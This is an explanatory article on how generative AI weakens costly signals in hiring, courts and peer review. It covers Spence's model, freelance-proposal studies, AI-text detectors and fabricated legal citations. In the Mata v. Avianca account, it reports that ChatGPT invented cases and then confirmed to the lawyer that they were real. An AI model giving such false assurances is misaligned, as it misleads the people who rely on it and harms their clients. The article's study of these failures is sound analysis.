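# When AI Makes Costly Signals Cheap in Law, Medicine and Peer Review

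## Why the cost of a document can be evidence

In economics, a costly signal is an act or document that is evidence of some quality because people who lack that quality need more time, effort or money to produce it than people who have it. Courts, insurers, hospitals and journals have long relied on such signals. A brief with forty case citations used to take a lawyer days to write, so a judge could reasonably suppose that the lawyer had studied the matter. Generative AI can now produce a similar-looking brief in minutes, but checking it often takes as long as before.

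Readers rely on a document's appearance because they have too little time, and often too little expertise, to check its content. A judge with a full docket does not reread every precedent, an editor does not rerun the analysis, and an insurer's reviewer does not examine the patient. They all want to know something they cannot observe directly, such as whether the author took care, knows the subject or has a serious claim, but they can see only length, order, vocabulary and references. *Most intellectual labour is proof of work* (Barretto, 2026) describes the same problem in offices, where managers must judge experts in fields they do not know, so they judge the report. It is a blog post and presents no data, but the theory it draws on is fifty years old.

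### Spence's model

The theory comes from a paper about hiring, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). It considers an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be until some time after hiring them. The employer can see characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age, which Spence called indices, and characteristics that they can change at a cost, which he called signals. His main example of a signal is education. He assumed for the sake of argument that education adds nothing to productivity, so any effect on wages has to come from what the employer infers from it.

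In his example, people in Group I produce 1 unit of value and people in Group II produce 2. Reaching education level *y* costs someone in Group I *y* and someone in Group II *y*/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone who reaches a certain level, *y\**, belongs to Group II, and so pays 2 to those who reach it and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping partway or going past *y\**, so each applicant chooses either no education or exactly *y\**. Group I chooses none if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1. Group II chooses *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and their work later confirms the employer's belief.

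Economists call this outcome separating because people of different quality send different signals, so the reader can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, everyone sends the same signal and the reader learns nothing from it. Spence found pooling outcomes in his model too. In one, every applicant acquires the education because the employer assumes anyone without it belongs to Group I, and the requirement persists even though the employer learns nothing from it. This can happen even if education costs both groups the same.

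A signal carries information because it costs more for a sender who lacks the hidden quality than for one who has it. Spence's "critical assumption" is that signaling costs fall as productivity rises. Without that difference, even a very expensive signal distinguishes nobody. Any expense beyond what is needed to separate the senders is waste. In Spence's example, raising *y\**, the education level employers require for the higher wage, from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the applicants no better and leaves the more productive group worse off.

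### A worked example, before and after AI

The same model works with a document in place of education. Suppose being believed is worth 8 to any sender. Each unit of the document, such as a page of argument with its sources, costs a careful sender 2 and a careless one 5, because the careful sender already knows the material. The careless sender will produce at most 8/5 = 1.6 units and the careful sender at most 8/2 = 4, so only the careful sender will meet a requirement between 1.6 and 4. Both will send the document if the reader asks for 1 unit, and neither will if the reader asks for 5.

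If AI cuts the costs to 0.2 and 0.3 per unit, a requirement of 3 units, which used to separate the two senders, costs them 0.6 and 0.9. Both will meet the requirement for a prize of 8. To tell them apart again, the reader must require between 26.7 and 40 units.

| Cost per unit (careful, careless) | Levels that separate | What the careful sender spends at the lowest such level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 1.6 to 4 | 3.2 |
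| 1 and 2.5 (both halved) | 3.2 to 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 26.7 to 40 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | none | – |

A court with a page limit cannot ask for 27 units, and an editor would not want to read that many. In Spence's example, if applicants could get only one or three units of education, one would be too few to deter Group I and three would be too many for Group II, so signaling would fail even though the costs still differed. When the costs are equal, signaling fails even without a limit, because careful and careless senders drop out at the same point.

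Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, note that a signal fails if AI lets everyone produce it at the low cost, but keeps some of its power if AI halves the cost for both kinds of sender. In the second case, if the requirement stays at 3 units, the careless sender's cost falls from 15 to 7.5, just under the prize, so careless senders start sending. To deter them, the reader must ask for more or let less depend on the document.

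In the last column of the table, the careful sender spends 5.3 to stand out after AI, up from 3.2 before, although each unit costs a tenth of what it did. The sum depends only on the ratio between the two costs, and AI has brought them closer together. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds the same effect in a fuller model where companies sell the assistance. In that model, easier imitation raises the output that able people need to produce, and the extra work can outweigh what AI saves them. Pooling can also return. Weaker senders save more effort with AI, so they start using it for documents of a lower standard. Over some range they can then improve a document more cheaply than an able person still working by hand, who would need a very large improvement to stand out and may decide it is not worth the trouble.

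Some outcomes fall between separating and pooling. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes a professor who can write a strong letter for either a strong student or a typical one. The letter costs the professor 4, and the professor values a hire at 10 for the strong student and 6 for the typical one. If employers always trusted strong letters, the professor would write them for typical students too, since 6 is more than 4, and employers lose twice as much from a bad hire as they gain from a good one. Employers therefore act on only two in three strong letters, the rate at which the professor no longer gains by exaggerating a typical student's merits, because two thirds of 6 is 4. If AI lowers the cost of the letter to 1, the same reasoning lowers the rate to one in six, and the professor's net gain from writing for a strong student falls from about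 2.7 to about 0.7, even though the letter costs less to write.

These calculations use assumed costs. Testing whether AI narrows the gap requires data, and some of the best comes from freelance job proposals, which Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied in *Making Talk Cheap*.

### Three jobs that cost does

Spence's model describes how costly signals sort senders. The labor of writing has also limited the number of documents people send and made writers take more care. When an appeal takes a weekend to write, few people file one, so a small office can handle the mail whether or not the right people wrote in. Lawyers once had to find a case to cite it, and they usually read some of it in the process. Citation was therefore an unintended test of diligence until a machine could supply citations without the search. This happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a federal judge sanctioned lawyers over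 a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

An institution can lose one of these and keep the others. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models early-career work that both shows a person's skill and builds it. Workers may buy AI output and submit it as their own. In the separating equilibrium, employers still learn who is able, but the workers who buy output put in less effort and build less skill. Students who submit AI essays are an obvious example. Barretto makes a similar complaint about business documents, whose value lay mostly in the thinking needed to write them.

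The limit on volume can also disappear by itself. Cetemen and Ozdenoren mention the fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily closed to submissions in 2023 under a flood of machine-written stories. An editor may recognize a bad story within a page but still have to open several hundred of them. A lawyer who lets AI draft a brief and then reads every case it cites has still taken care, though the brief no longer looks any different from a careless colleague's. The distinction between volume and care matters for remedies because a fee or quota can reduce the number of submissions without making anyone check the cases they cite.

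### Ordeals, and what the cost may measure instead

Economists use the term "ordeal" for a burden that limits how many people claim something, whether or not it picks out the deserving. Eyal and Herlitz, who write on the ethics of using ordeals, list long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, explained why a government might impose such a burden on purpose. One person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10, but the government cannot tell them apart. If claiming the benefit involves a burden of 11 units, the first person still claims and comes out 89 ahead, while the second does not claim. Unlike the senders in Spence's model, both people face the same burden, and they act differently because they stand to gain different amounts. Wojtowicz and DeDeo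 count this as a second way for a signal to work. It is just as vulnerable to AI, because if software cuts the burden from 11 to 1, both people claim.

The example works only if the burden is the same for everyone or lighter for those in need. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients, but often they burden intended recipients more. Someone who would gain 100 but works two shifts and reads English slowly may face a burden of 120 and give up, while someone who would gain 10 has a free afternoon and a cousin who practices law, so the form ends up selecting for leisure and connections. Eyal and Herlitz report another objection, which no improvement in targeting would answer. Some scholars hold that it is humiliating to make people perform tasks outside their competence for benefits they are already entitled to.

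Spence's kind of signal has the same weakness. Polished English takes native speakers less effort, whatever the merit of the science or the claim, so a reader who rewards polish is partly rewarding birthplace. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) provides evidence on this. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and the study compared employers' and investors' judgments of the writers' expertise with the writers' actual records. Evaluators were 4 to 9 percent less accurate overall when writers had access to ChatGPT. In the paper's model, the effect depends on whether experts or non-experts benefit more from AI. Non-experts benefited slightly more across the whole sample, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts clearly benefited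 more, and evaluators became more accurate. A plausible reading is that the language barrier had been hiding these writers' expertise, and AI removed that barrier.

### How a language model writes, and how detectors work

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Later training steers it toward helpful and accurate answers, but it still writes in basically the same way.

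That procedure does not involve looking anything up. A reference has a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title in the usual style of the field, a journal, a volume and a page. The full reference for a famous paper appears many times in the training data, and the model will usually reproduce it correctly. For an obscure point, the training data may contain only the pattern. The model can then fill each slot with something likely, perhaps a real author in the field and a real journal, and produce a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Court citations are just as regular and go wrong in the same way. A reference to a case or paper that does not exist is called a fabricated citation. Many current systems can search the web or a legal database before they answer, which helps a good deal, but a model can still cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support.

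Without software, readers are bad at spotting machine text, so they can't reliably discount it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a field experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94 percent of the exam answers written by AI and gave the AI answers higher marks than real students got. Developers train some AI-text detectors on large samples of human and machine writing to pick up differences in vocabulary and rhythm. Other detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage's words are, because machine text tends to keep to likely words. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering that threshold catches more machine text but also accuses more innocent people.

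A detector with seemingly low error rates can still flag many innocent authors. If 100 of 1,000 manuscripts are machine-written, a detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 90 machine-written manuscripts and 45 human ones, so one in three accused authors is innocent. People who write plain or formulaic prose, including many who write in a second language, are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even a correct flag concerns only the wording, so it cannot distinguish a careful researcher who had AI tidy the grammar from someone who had it invent the results.

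To watermark text, an AI company builds a hidden statistical pattern into the model's choice of words, and anyone with the key can test for it. This requires the company's cooperation, and a determined user can defeat it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that, under fairly natural assumptions, an attacker with limited resources can remove any strong watermark without spoiling the text.

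## Freelance job proposals: a writing signal measured before and after AI

Researchers can test whether AI has weakened a signal only if they know how much work a writer put into a document, how good it looked, how the reader responded and whether the writer deserved that response. They rarely know how long a lawyer spent on a brief, and a journal may never learn which of its papers were careful. Freelancer.com, a website where people hire remote workers for small jobs, records all four. It also records which proposals workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, so researchers can identify those without an AI detector, but they can't see who used an outside tool such as ChatGPT.

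An employer posts a job on the site, such as building a web page. Workers reply with a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. The employer can see each worker's ratings and past jobs, hires one of them or nobody, and rates the work afterward. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them.

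### Measuring effort and tailoring

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and their application. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

A language model scored the signal by comparing each proposal with its job post and awarding 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood what the employer wanted. The other four concerned things a worker could reuse in every application, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was more than 96 percent identical to another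 by the same worker. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

Tailoring gets the extra weight because it used to take fresh work for every application. Good English takes almost no effort per application, since a worker can polish one proposal and paste it into a hundred applications. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal from the job post and the worker's profile in one click. Employers cannot see who has used it.

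### What the proposals were worth

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers seem to have cared about the tailoring, since qualities that could be reused across proposals had no clear effect on hiring on their own.

The score also reflected effort. The same worker tended to score higher on proposals they spent longer writing, so the pattern was not just due to diligent people also being good writers. Among workers who got the job, those with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. That link shrank by about 41 percent once Galdin and Silbert controlled for the time spent on the proposal. Time spent was itself a strong predictor of a good result, and although employers could not see it,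 they could see how well the proposal was tailored.

For jobs posted after late March 2024, one standard deviation of score was worth only about $15, even though a standard deviation had grown to more than 4 points. Among proposals written with the site's tool, the link between effort and score turned negative, with workers who spent longer getting lower scores. These proposals averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, so a worwho accepted the tool's draft within seconds looked more attentive than most people had in 2022. Perhaps the slower workers were replacing parts of the draft with their own, less closely matched words, but the click data can't be used to confirm this.

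The score also stopped predicting five-star work. The later sample is smaller, with 1,659 hires against 8,185, but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Time spent on the proposal still predicted good work almost as well as before. Careful workers still did better jobs, but employers had lost a way of finding them.

The proposals' scores became more spread out after AI, presumably because some workers used it and others did not. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference was no longer much help in predicting who would do the job well. A signal can therefore lose its value without complete pooling, in which everyone sends the same signal.

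### A simulated market without signals

These comparisons don't show whom employers hired instead. Nobody can observe a worker's ability directly, and AI may also have changed how well people code and which jobs employers post. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, as in Spence's theory. They inferred each worker's ability, and what it would cost that worker to do the job, from the bid and the time spent applying. Then they simulated the same market without proposals, so that workers competed on price and employers had only things like ratings and country to go on.

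In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers in this market tend to have somewhat higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they are hired less when employers choose on price. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, with 24 percent fewer hires per application. The average winning bid falls by 5 percent. Employers as a group are about as well off, because they pay less for weaker workers. Workers' total surplus (what they earn beyond their costs) falls by 4 percent.

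The 19 and 14 percent figures describe a hypothetical market in which employers learn nothing from proposals, whereas employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. The figures also depend on the model's estimates of ability. They are better read as an estimate of how much the old signal mattered than as a forecast.

### How employers adapted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the tool's launch more closely. The site offered the tool only to workers on certain paid plans, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, based on how many distinctive words a proposal shares with the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously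 sent generic proposals gained the most from access, which narrowed the gap between them and workers who had always tailored their proposals.

Before hiring, employers on the site often open a private chat with a few applicants, which the paper calls a callback. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Part of the drop could have occurred because an extra matching word may matter less when every proposal already has many. But the advantage of a tailored proposal shrank at every level of tailoring, which suggests that employers had begun to give tailoring less weight.

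The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for proposals written without the tool, by 36 percent compared with 70 percent for proposals written with it. Some workers in the first group may have been using ChatGPT instead. Still, workers who kept tailoring by hand probably benefited much less from it, because employers had no reliable way of knowing they had done so. The link weakened more among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch than among those who had not, perhaps because they knew what proposals used to look like.

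Employers turned to work histories when deciding whom to call back. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22 percent, although the link between reputation and final offers hardly changed. It is unclear how well reputation can replace proposals as a signal. In Galdin and Silbert's data, it predicted five-star work both before and after ChatGPT. But they also estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3 percent of the variation in the ability that proposals used to reveal. Newcomers also have no history to show, and even before ChatGPT, 71 percent of the workers applying for these coding jobs had never won a job on the site.

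Cui and colleagues found no visible change in bids, wages or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. These results only partly conflict with the simulation. The simulated hiring rate falls by only about 1.5 percent because employers still hire someone, and market totals don't measure the quality of the workers hired. The predicted 5 percent fall in winning bids does conflict with the findings, but the study covers only the first five months after the launch, when employers still found the proposals somewhat useful.

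Most workers who used the tool barely edited its drafts, and over three quarters of the proposals went out within a minute. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference relative to the average of 0.44 percent. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not explain the difference.

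### When AI makes a signal more informative

On Freelancer.com the signal lost value, but Cowgill and colleagues show that this need not happen. In their model, a writer sends a pitch whose quality is the sum of four things:

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is the amount by which AI improves a particular person's pitch, and it is zero when AI is unavailable. The reader sees only the total and wants to know the expertise. Effort turns out not to matter for accuracy, because in equilibrium all writers choose the same amount and the reader can subtract it. The reader's average squared error is then

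average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the signal. If the signal tracks expertise perfectly, ρ² is 1 and the error is zero. If the two are unrelated, ρ² is 0 and the reader might as well guess that everyone is average.

Suppose that expertise, boost and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, half the variation in the signal comes from expertise and half from noise, so ρ² is 1/2 and the error is 0.50. With AI, the paper's formula for ρ² reduces to (1 + *c*)²/(3 + 2*c*), where *c* is the covariance between expertise and boost. This covariance is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if non-experts do.

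| Case | Variance of the signal | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI boost unrelated to expertise (*c* = 0) | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Experts gain more (*c* = 0.8) | 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Non-experts gain more (*c* = −0.8) | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it acts as extra noise. The signals spread out and the reader learns less from them, which resembles what happened on Freelancer.com. If experts gain much more than others, the signals spread out even further, but the differences between them match expertise more closely, and the reader makes fewer mistakes than before AI. With these variances, the reader breaks even when the covariance between the boost and expertise is about 0.37, because experts have to gain enough more than others to offset the noise that AI adds.

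The paper illustrates this with an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes science videos. Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated them blind. The tool improved both people's work, but the artist, who could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history, benefited much more.

### Testing the model on pitches

In pitch experiments that Cowgill and colleagues ran in 2023, 343 writers each wrote one pitch in a field where they had experience and one in a field where they had none, then revised both with ChatGPT. The 801 evaluators estimated the probability that each writer was an expert.

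The 4 to 9 percent increase in screening error comes from two measures. Evaluators' uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities they gave, rose by about 4 percent. The squared gap between their estimates and the truth rose by up to 9 percent when measured in logarithms, which give a lot of weight to small errors, but its plain average hardly moved, from 0.304 to 0.307. A likely reason is that, with ChatGPT, the share of estimates that were almost exactly right fell from 22 to 19 percent, while the share that were badly wrong also fell slightly, from 17 to 16 percent. ChatGPT seems to have made evaluators less sure more than it misled them.

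The evaluators were not good at identifying experts even without ChatGPT. Half the pitches came from experts, so answering "50 percent" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. Their estimates did contain some information, since on average they gave experts higher probabilities than non-experts. But a short pitch from a stranger was a weak signal even before AI, so the evaluators had little accuracy to lose.

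The results for writers from non-English-speaking countries are the best evidence that AI can help a reader. The estimated covariance was positive (0.056) for this group and negative (−0.034) for writers from English-speaking countries. Expertise is coded as 0 or 1 in these data, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.37 in the example above. On the logarithmic measure, errors rose by roughly 19 percent for writers from English-speaking countries and fell by roughly 16 percent for the others. The researchers suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the field's English terms and can use them to guide ChatGPT, even if their general English is weak. A non-expert with the same level of English knows fewer of these terms.

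This finding is encouraging but rests mainly on one measure. Evaluators' uncertainty about these writers did not clearly fall, and ChatGPT raised the ratings of their pitches less than those of other writers' pitches, the opposite of what the model predicts.

The design differs from a real market in two ways. Evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, whereas an employer usually has to guess. The ChatGPT version was also always a second draft, so some of the improvement may have come from revising the pitch at all.

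Evaluators also wanted other evidence when the writer had used ChatGPT. They said they would pay 6 to 9 percent more, or about $2 extra per pitch, for a background check on a job candidate or market research on a business idea, though they did not have to spend real money. In a follow-up survey about hiring, the most popular alternative was an interview. Tuck School of Business reports that Galdin similarly suggests live tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a project before committing to the rest.

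### What carries over to courts, clinics and journals

The discounting of everyone's proposals probably carries over to courts and journals. A judge or editor who has seen many polished but careless documents has reason to trust polish less, even when a careful person wrote the document without AI. The possible gain for experts held back by their English probably carries over too, since a scientist with good results may become easier to recognize.

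Galdin and Silbert also note that making writing easier can destroy a signal when people write to persuade, but can improve the information when they write to inform. Their example of the second is employers who use AI to write clearer job descriptions. Many professional documents both persuade and inform. A clinical note informs the next doctor and also supports a bill, so the same tool could make it more useful to one reader and less trustworthy to another.

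The effects may differ in size in other fields. Most of the proposals took less than two minutes to write, and the jobs paid around $100. A legal brief or a scientific paper used to take days or months, so AI may save far more work, but these documents also give a reader much more to examine. An employer finds out within days or weeks whether a freelancer was any good, while an editor may wait years to learn that a result was wrong, and so has less chance to notice that a familiar sign of quality has become unreliable.

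Employers can also ignore most of their applicants, which a court cannot do with its cases. A judge also cannot properly decide a claim on the reputation of the person who brings it, and people who go to court without a lawyer seldom have a reputation to offer. Freelancer.com limits how many bids a worker can make each month, from 6 on a free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that included the AI tool. Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why they saw no surge in applications after the tool launched. Applications per job still rose from 29 to 63 over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied.

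Courts and journals have one advantage over the employers because briefs and papers cite sources, which a reader willing to take the time can look up. A proposal is mostly a promise about future work, and an employer cannot check it until the work is done.

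## Fabricated citations in court

Judges in the United States and other common-law countries follow earlier decisions, so lawyers back each legal point with a citation to a case that decided it. A citation gives the names of the parties, the court, the year and where the decision is printed. For example, "29 F.4th 647" means page 647 of volume 29 of the *Federal Reporter*, fourth series, which publishes federal appeals court decisions. Anyone with a legal database can check within a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the lawyer's point requires reading it, and a brief may cite forty cases.

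Judges have mostly left that reading to the lawyers. The other side has good reason to look for mistakes, and a lawyer who misleads a judge may have to appear before the same judge next month. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge John Bush quoted the Supreme Court's remark that the system works only when lawyers and courts can "rely on one another's representations". Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies in federal trial courts, a lawyer's signature also certifies that the filing rests on a reasonable inquiry, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The legal arguments must have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Signing takes a careless lawyer no more effort than a careful one, so a signature is informative only because courts can punish a false one.

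### From *Mata v. Avianca* to six-figure penalties

The first well-known failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief with six invented cases. When the judge questioned the cases, Schwartz filed more papers that relied on them. According to The Criterion AI, a website on AI and law, Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said yes. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The judge found bad faith because of the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements, not because they used ChatGPT.

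The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that guess naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

*Whiting* shows how far the problem had gone by March 2026. Two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed briefs in three appeals from a dispute over a city's fireworks show. A footnote in the city's brief suggested that some of their citations were bad. The judges found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact, not counting any that might have been mere sloppiness. They ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every case they had cited and to explain whether they had used AI and how they had checked the briefs. The lawyers refused, arguing that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, so the court never learned how the false citations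 came about. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the city's legal fees and twice its costs.

One of the false citations was to "Jones v. Hamilton County" at 29 F.4th 647, but that page belongs to an unfair-competition case from another court. The real *Jones v. Hamilton County* is an unpublished decision from 2023. The brief claimed it exempted people without lawyers from a certain kind of sanction, but the court in *Jones* had upheld exactly that sanction, as anyone who had read the decision would have known.

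To set the penalty, the judges had to check every citation in the briefs. Bush added that the judges would now have to verify everything Irion and Egli write, and that the two lawyers' clients would suffer from the same suspicion. A court that catches a lawyer can withdraw its trust from that lawyer alone. This is fairer to careful colleagues than what happened on Freelancer.com, where employers gave less weight to everybody's proposals because they could not tell who had used AI. But Irion and Egli had both been in trouble for dishonesty toward courts before, so they are poor examples of the ordinary busy lawyer who trusts a chatbot once.

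The largest US penalty so far came out of a family dispute over an Oregon winery, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Over five months the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). After the fabrications were discovered, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that went with them, which the court called a coverup. Fines and fees came to about $110,000 over two orders, in December 2025 and March 2026. The ABA Journal reported that the judge called the case a "notorious outlier", and the next largest US total is about $85,600. Local rules required an Oregon lawyer to review the filings of the out-of-state lawyer who ran the case, but the Oregon lawyer said in his defense that he had taken no part in the briefing and had not known about this duty, according to Oregon Catalyst's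 *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*.

In Nebraska, Omaha lawyer Greg Lake had his license suspended over an appeal brief he filed for a husband in a divorce case about property and child custody. The state supreme court listed 20 faulty authorities in the brief, according to *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026) by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Only four were invented cases. Most of the others were real cases, rules or statutes with false quotations or holdings. Press reports gave a higher figure, 57 bad references out of 63, which was the opposing lawyer's count. Lake denied using AI and said he had uploaded the wrong draft after his computer broke.

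The court did not decide whether AI was involved, because a lawyer's duties are the same either way. In March 2026 it struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred Lake for discipline. A local television station reported in April that the chief justice had suspended Lake until further notice, after Lake admitted in an affidavit to using AI. The husband also lost his appeal, although a client can hardly check a lawyer's citations.

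Courts elsewhere have tried to make lawyers pay for the work their false citations create. In a 2024 child custody case in British Columbia, the opposing lawyers checked the precedents a lawyer had cited and found that they were false. The judge ordered that lawyer to pay personally for the time this took, according to Inforrm (2025), a media-law blog.

An invented case is weaker evidence against a claim than one might expect. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who file them still win "because they were right on the merits". But Bush quotes a California court's observation that AI tools are more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports what the user wants to argue. If so, a fake citation is some evidence that the lawyer's argument had little or no legal support.

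### Counting the cases

Charlotin keeps the main record of these incidents, a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about. Many entries record only a warning. On October 10, 2026, it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States.

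Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers and 885 involving self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, put the number of documented US cases at about 955, out of roughly 40 million lawsuits Americans had filed since the start of 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but nobody knows how many other lawsuits contained a false citation that went unnoticed.

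The database has grown quickly. Its total was 206 in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 912 in late January 2026 according to Charlotin's own page, and 1,545 in June 2026 according to a blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | 206 | – |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | about 3.6 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | about 4.9 |
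| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | about 5.0 |

The total number of cases in Charlotin's table keeps rising, but the pace hardly changed between the first and second halves of this year's figures. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* (2026) reports US figures consistent with this, despite its headline. Recorded errors rose from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter of that year, then stayed nearly level in the first quarter of 2026. The table shows when Charlotin added cases, which may be some time after the decisions, so it is at best weak evidence of a leveling-off.

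### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) studied which lawyers were involved in the US court orders in the database up to October 2025. She covered 114 cases and 129 law firms or government offices. Half of these offices were lawyers practicing alone, and another 40 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant's in 31 percent. Only 34 of the orders named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

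One explanation is that a lawyer working alone has nobody to check citations. A large firm has junior staff to do this, which probably also made its briefs look more thorough before AI. ChatGPT lets a solo lawyer produce a long, heavily referenced brief without that staff. However, Pfefferkorn also says small and solo practices dominate the profession, so they would make up much of the list even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. Large firms may also be better at catching their opponents' mistakes.

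The problem has since appeared among government lawyers. The Georgia Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from practicing before it for six months over false citations in a murder case, as the ABA Journal reported in *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. A federal government lawyer was at fault in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), decided by a court in North Carolina. Training does not always prevent these errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had to pay $2,500 over false quotations, although he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

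### Do sanctions deter?

Many judges have concluded that the early penalties were too light. One New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In *Whiting*, Bush chose a fine of $15,000 partly because smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate", and cited the continued cases as proof.

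A rising number of recorded cases does not by itself show that fines are failing. The number depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often they leave a false citation in, and how often a court notices and writes about it. A fine mainly affects how carefully lawyers check. If AI use grows quickly enough, the number will rise even when each user becomes more careful.

Courts and opponents are probably also noticing more fabricated citations, because they now know what to look for and software can help. In a Kansas case from January 2026, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned a self-represented plaintiff without determining whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his own citation checker and found at least two invented or false items. He told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than the database held.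 If he is right, better detection alone could keep the count rising for years.

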